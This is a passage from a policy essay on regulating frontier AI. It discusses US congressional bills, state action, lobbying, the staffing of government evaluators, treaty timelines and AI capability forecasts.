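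Trump has encouraged the AI industry to police itself, and only 31% of adults approve of how he handles AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. Trump may not want to veto a popular bill, especially after promising joint guardrails with China. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might benefit from aligning their bills with the White House's March framework, which covers issues including child protection, electricity prices and copyright. Trump might sign a combined bill, but he could demand weaker rules for frontier models in return.

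Congress is also slow. Saxena reported that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. Bills that don't pass by 3 January expire, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would reduce their power.

Some signs suggest that Congress might move faster next year. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, has won a seat in the House. Nat Purser, who campaigns for compulsory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. I still expect a law on audits and incident reports before a licensing system, because a modest law could attract Republicans who don't want the government deciding which models companies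 may release.

States can act without Trump's signature, unless federal law stops them. Democrats gained six governorships and took full control of six more states. California Governor Newsom has asked officials for new safety proposals, possibly including a "kill switch" for frontier models, according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026).

### Campaign money and lobbying

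The AI industry is funding both sides of the debate over regulation. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put tens of millions of dollars into electing candidates friendly to AI and lobbying for light regulation. They are among the main backers of Leading the Future, a political group that said it raised $125 million in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. In December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s and costing at least $1 million.

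Money can buy advertisements without changing many votes, so these sums don't show who is winning the argument. Money may have more influence after an election, when legislators settle details that few voters follow. California's governor vetoed the state's stricter 2024 bill after large technology companies opposed it, and New York's bill lost its ban on unreasonably dangerous models in the rewrite. Companies also adapt to new majorities. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has been looking for Democratic lobbyists.

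### Evaluators, inspectors and computers

CAISI would carry out much of the work under the federal bills. In the 2026 budget, Congress set aside up to $10 million to expand it, about what Anthropic spent every seven hours last year. At $250,000 per person a year, including overheads, that would pay for 40 people for a year, with nothing left for computers. If CAISI instead spent it all on renting H100 chips at $2 an hour, it could run about 570 of them for a year.

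Britain's AI Security Institute is much better off. In 2025 it had £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers, and the government has since announced another £120 million. The largest of those supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips roughly comparable to H100s. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy all of them for about 18 months. But the institute mostly needs to run models, which takes far less computing power than training them.

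The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and engineers. Only some of them work on the most advanced models. The office has offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with assessing severe risks. It has the strongest legal powers of the three bodies, but because it must buy in much of its technical expertise, it may find it hard to argue with OpenAI's engineers about their own model.

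How many people would be enough? Suppose five developers each release four frontier models a year, and ten evaluators spend six weeks on each. With 45 working weeks in a year:

Evaluators needed = 5 × 4 × 10 × 6 ÷ 45 = about 27

CAISI's 40 people would be just enough to test every release if they did nothing else. If each developer released a model every month, CAISI would need 80 people. Ten permanent evaluators inside each company would add another 50. These figures exclude the lawyers who would enforce the rules. Even 150 people at $250,000 each would cost $37.5 million a year, slightly more than Anthropic spends in a day.

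Staff are harder to find than funding. A government must compete with AI laboratories that pay far more, and US federal agencies took about 100 days on average to fill a post in 2023, not counting any delay for a security clearance. Private evaluators are scarce too. If every developer needs an auditor at once, a few small organisations such as METR and Irregular will end up checking much of the industry.

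Interpretability has more potential recruits than jobs. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety of all kinds, but the Alignment Project received over 800 applications for 60 grants. Even if some were weak, funding more of these applicants and negotiating access to models for them is probably the quickest way to expand the field.

A treaty would need a larger organisation. The IAEA employs about 2,500 people and has a regular budget of a little over €400 million, about what Anthropic spends in two weeks. Governments could afford an AI equivalent. But its inspectors would need to understand both data centres and model training. Under MIRI's draft treaty, many of them would have to come from the United States and China, whose companies want to hire the same people.

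### How long laws, treaties and research take

| Measure | Start | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Introduced January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| EU rules for the most advanced models | AI Act proposed April 2021 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | Over 5 years until enforcement |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Talks opened October 1958 | October 1963 | 5 years |
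| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | Talks opened November 1981 | June 1988 | 6½ years |

One danger of slow lawmaking is that the technology can change before the law passes. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during negotiations. California was faster partly because its law imposed fewer requirements and because companies already published most of the required documents.

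The nuclear test ban took five years to negotiate, but the final talks in Moscow lasted less than two weeks once both sides had given up on banning underground tests. Leaving small experiments out of an AI treaty could also save time.

If the SAFE AI Act became law in July 2027, its 18-month delay would end in January 2029. If Trump vetoed it and Congress couldn't override him, supporters might have to wait for a new president in January 2029. A law passed in July 2029 would mostly apply from January 2031.

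Research has no fixed schedule. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that he would bet on interpretability becoming a dependable way to diagnose models within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), although Anthropic set a goal of 2027. Chips with built-in verification devices would not be common before mid-2032, even on the most optimistic estimate described earlier. AI may speed up the research, since Cammarata already uses it to interpret neurons, but it won't speed up a Senate vote.

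### Which forecast each response depends on

The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts on 10 November. Everyone who wrote the update thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Others expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology safely. Since then, AI has come to lead a quarter of the research at a frontier laboratory, which weakens their case on how fast capabilities will grow. Their point about adoption still matters for jobs and productivity, but it is less reassuring about recursive self-improvement,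 which a single company could pursue without waiting for others to adopt it.

The table compares two scenarios, one in which AI that can replace the best AI researchers arrives in late 2027 and one in which it arrives five years later. The start dates assume that governments begin work in 2027.

| Response | Possible start | If such AI arrives in late 2027 | If it arrives in late 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
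| EU powers to inspect and restrict models | In force now | In time | In time |
| SAFE AI Act's emergency authority | Mid-2027 | Barely in time | In time |
| Most of the SAFE AI Act | January 2029 | Over a year late | Almost four years early |
| Interpretability as a dependable diagnosis | 2030–2035 | Late | Could be either |
| Treaty limiting training runs | 2032, after five years of talks | Late | Barely in time |
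| Verification devices in most new chips | Mid-2032 or later | Late | Barely in time at best |

If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, governments should put most of their effort into powers and staff they can use next year. On the slower forecast, they have time to write careful standards, train evaluators and negotiate a treaty, and can give more weight to the downsides of restrictions. Some steps, such as hiring evaluators, make sense on either forecast. A government that hires them too early loses a few million dollars, which is a smaller loss than being unable to test the most important models.

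A late response could still be useful. The group's forecasts imply a 35–65% chance that AI won't beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, so a law that took effect on 1 January 2028 could well be early enough. Forecasts can also change faster than laws, so a legislature that waits for forecasters to agree will probably act too late. Before this update, even the author who expected automated AI researchers soonest gave them only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

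Governments can also push back the deadline by slowing research. In the earlier example with two-month generations, a 90-day wait with research at half speed made each generation take three and a half months. Six generations would then take 21 months instead of 12, and the nine months gained would cover half of the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay. A modest speed limit is therefore more useful under the fast forecast, where most of the other responses would come late or barely in time.

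### Ways to start sooner

Emergency powers are the fastest option, though officials had to improvise when they used export controls against Anthropic in June. Congress could pass the SAFE AI Act's emergency authority first, requiring written findings and allowing a quick court appeal, and leave the detailed standards for later. It could also attach a short provision to a must-pass bill, as its leaders plan to do by adding the Chip Security Act to this year's defence bill. Trump would find it harder to veto the whole defence bill over one section on AI than to veto a separate AI bill.

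The 18-month delay need not apply to everything. A regulator needs time to write standards, but government evaluators could start work at the companies within weeks if CAISI had enough of them. OpenAI has already agreed to admit outside evaluators, so Congress could make these voluntary arrangements a legal duty and improve the terms later.

A treaty can also be introduced in stages, as MIRI suggests. The United States and China could exchange notices of large training runs under an executive agreement, which needs no Senate vote, while their engineers test power meters and network monitors at a few data centres. If the fast forecast proves right, the notices may be the only part ready in time, so the two governments should agree from the start on what they will do when a notice alarms one of them.
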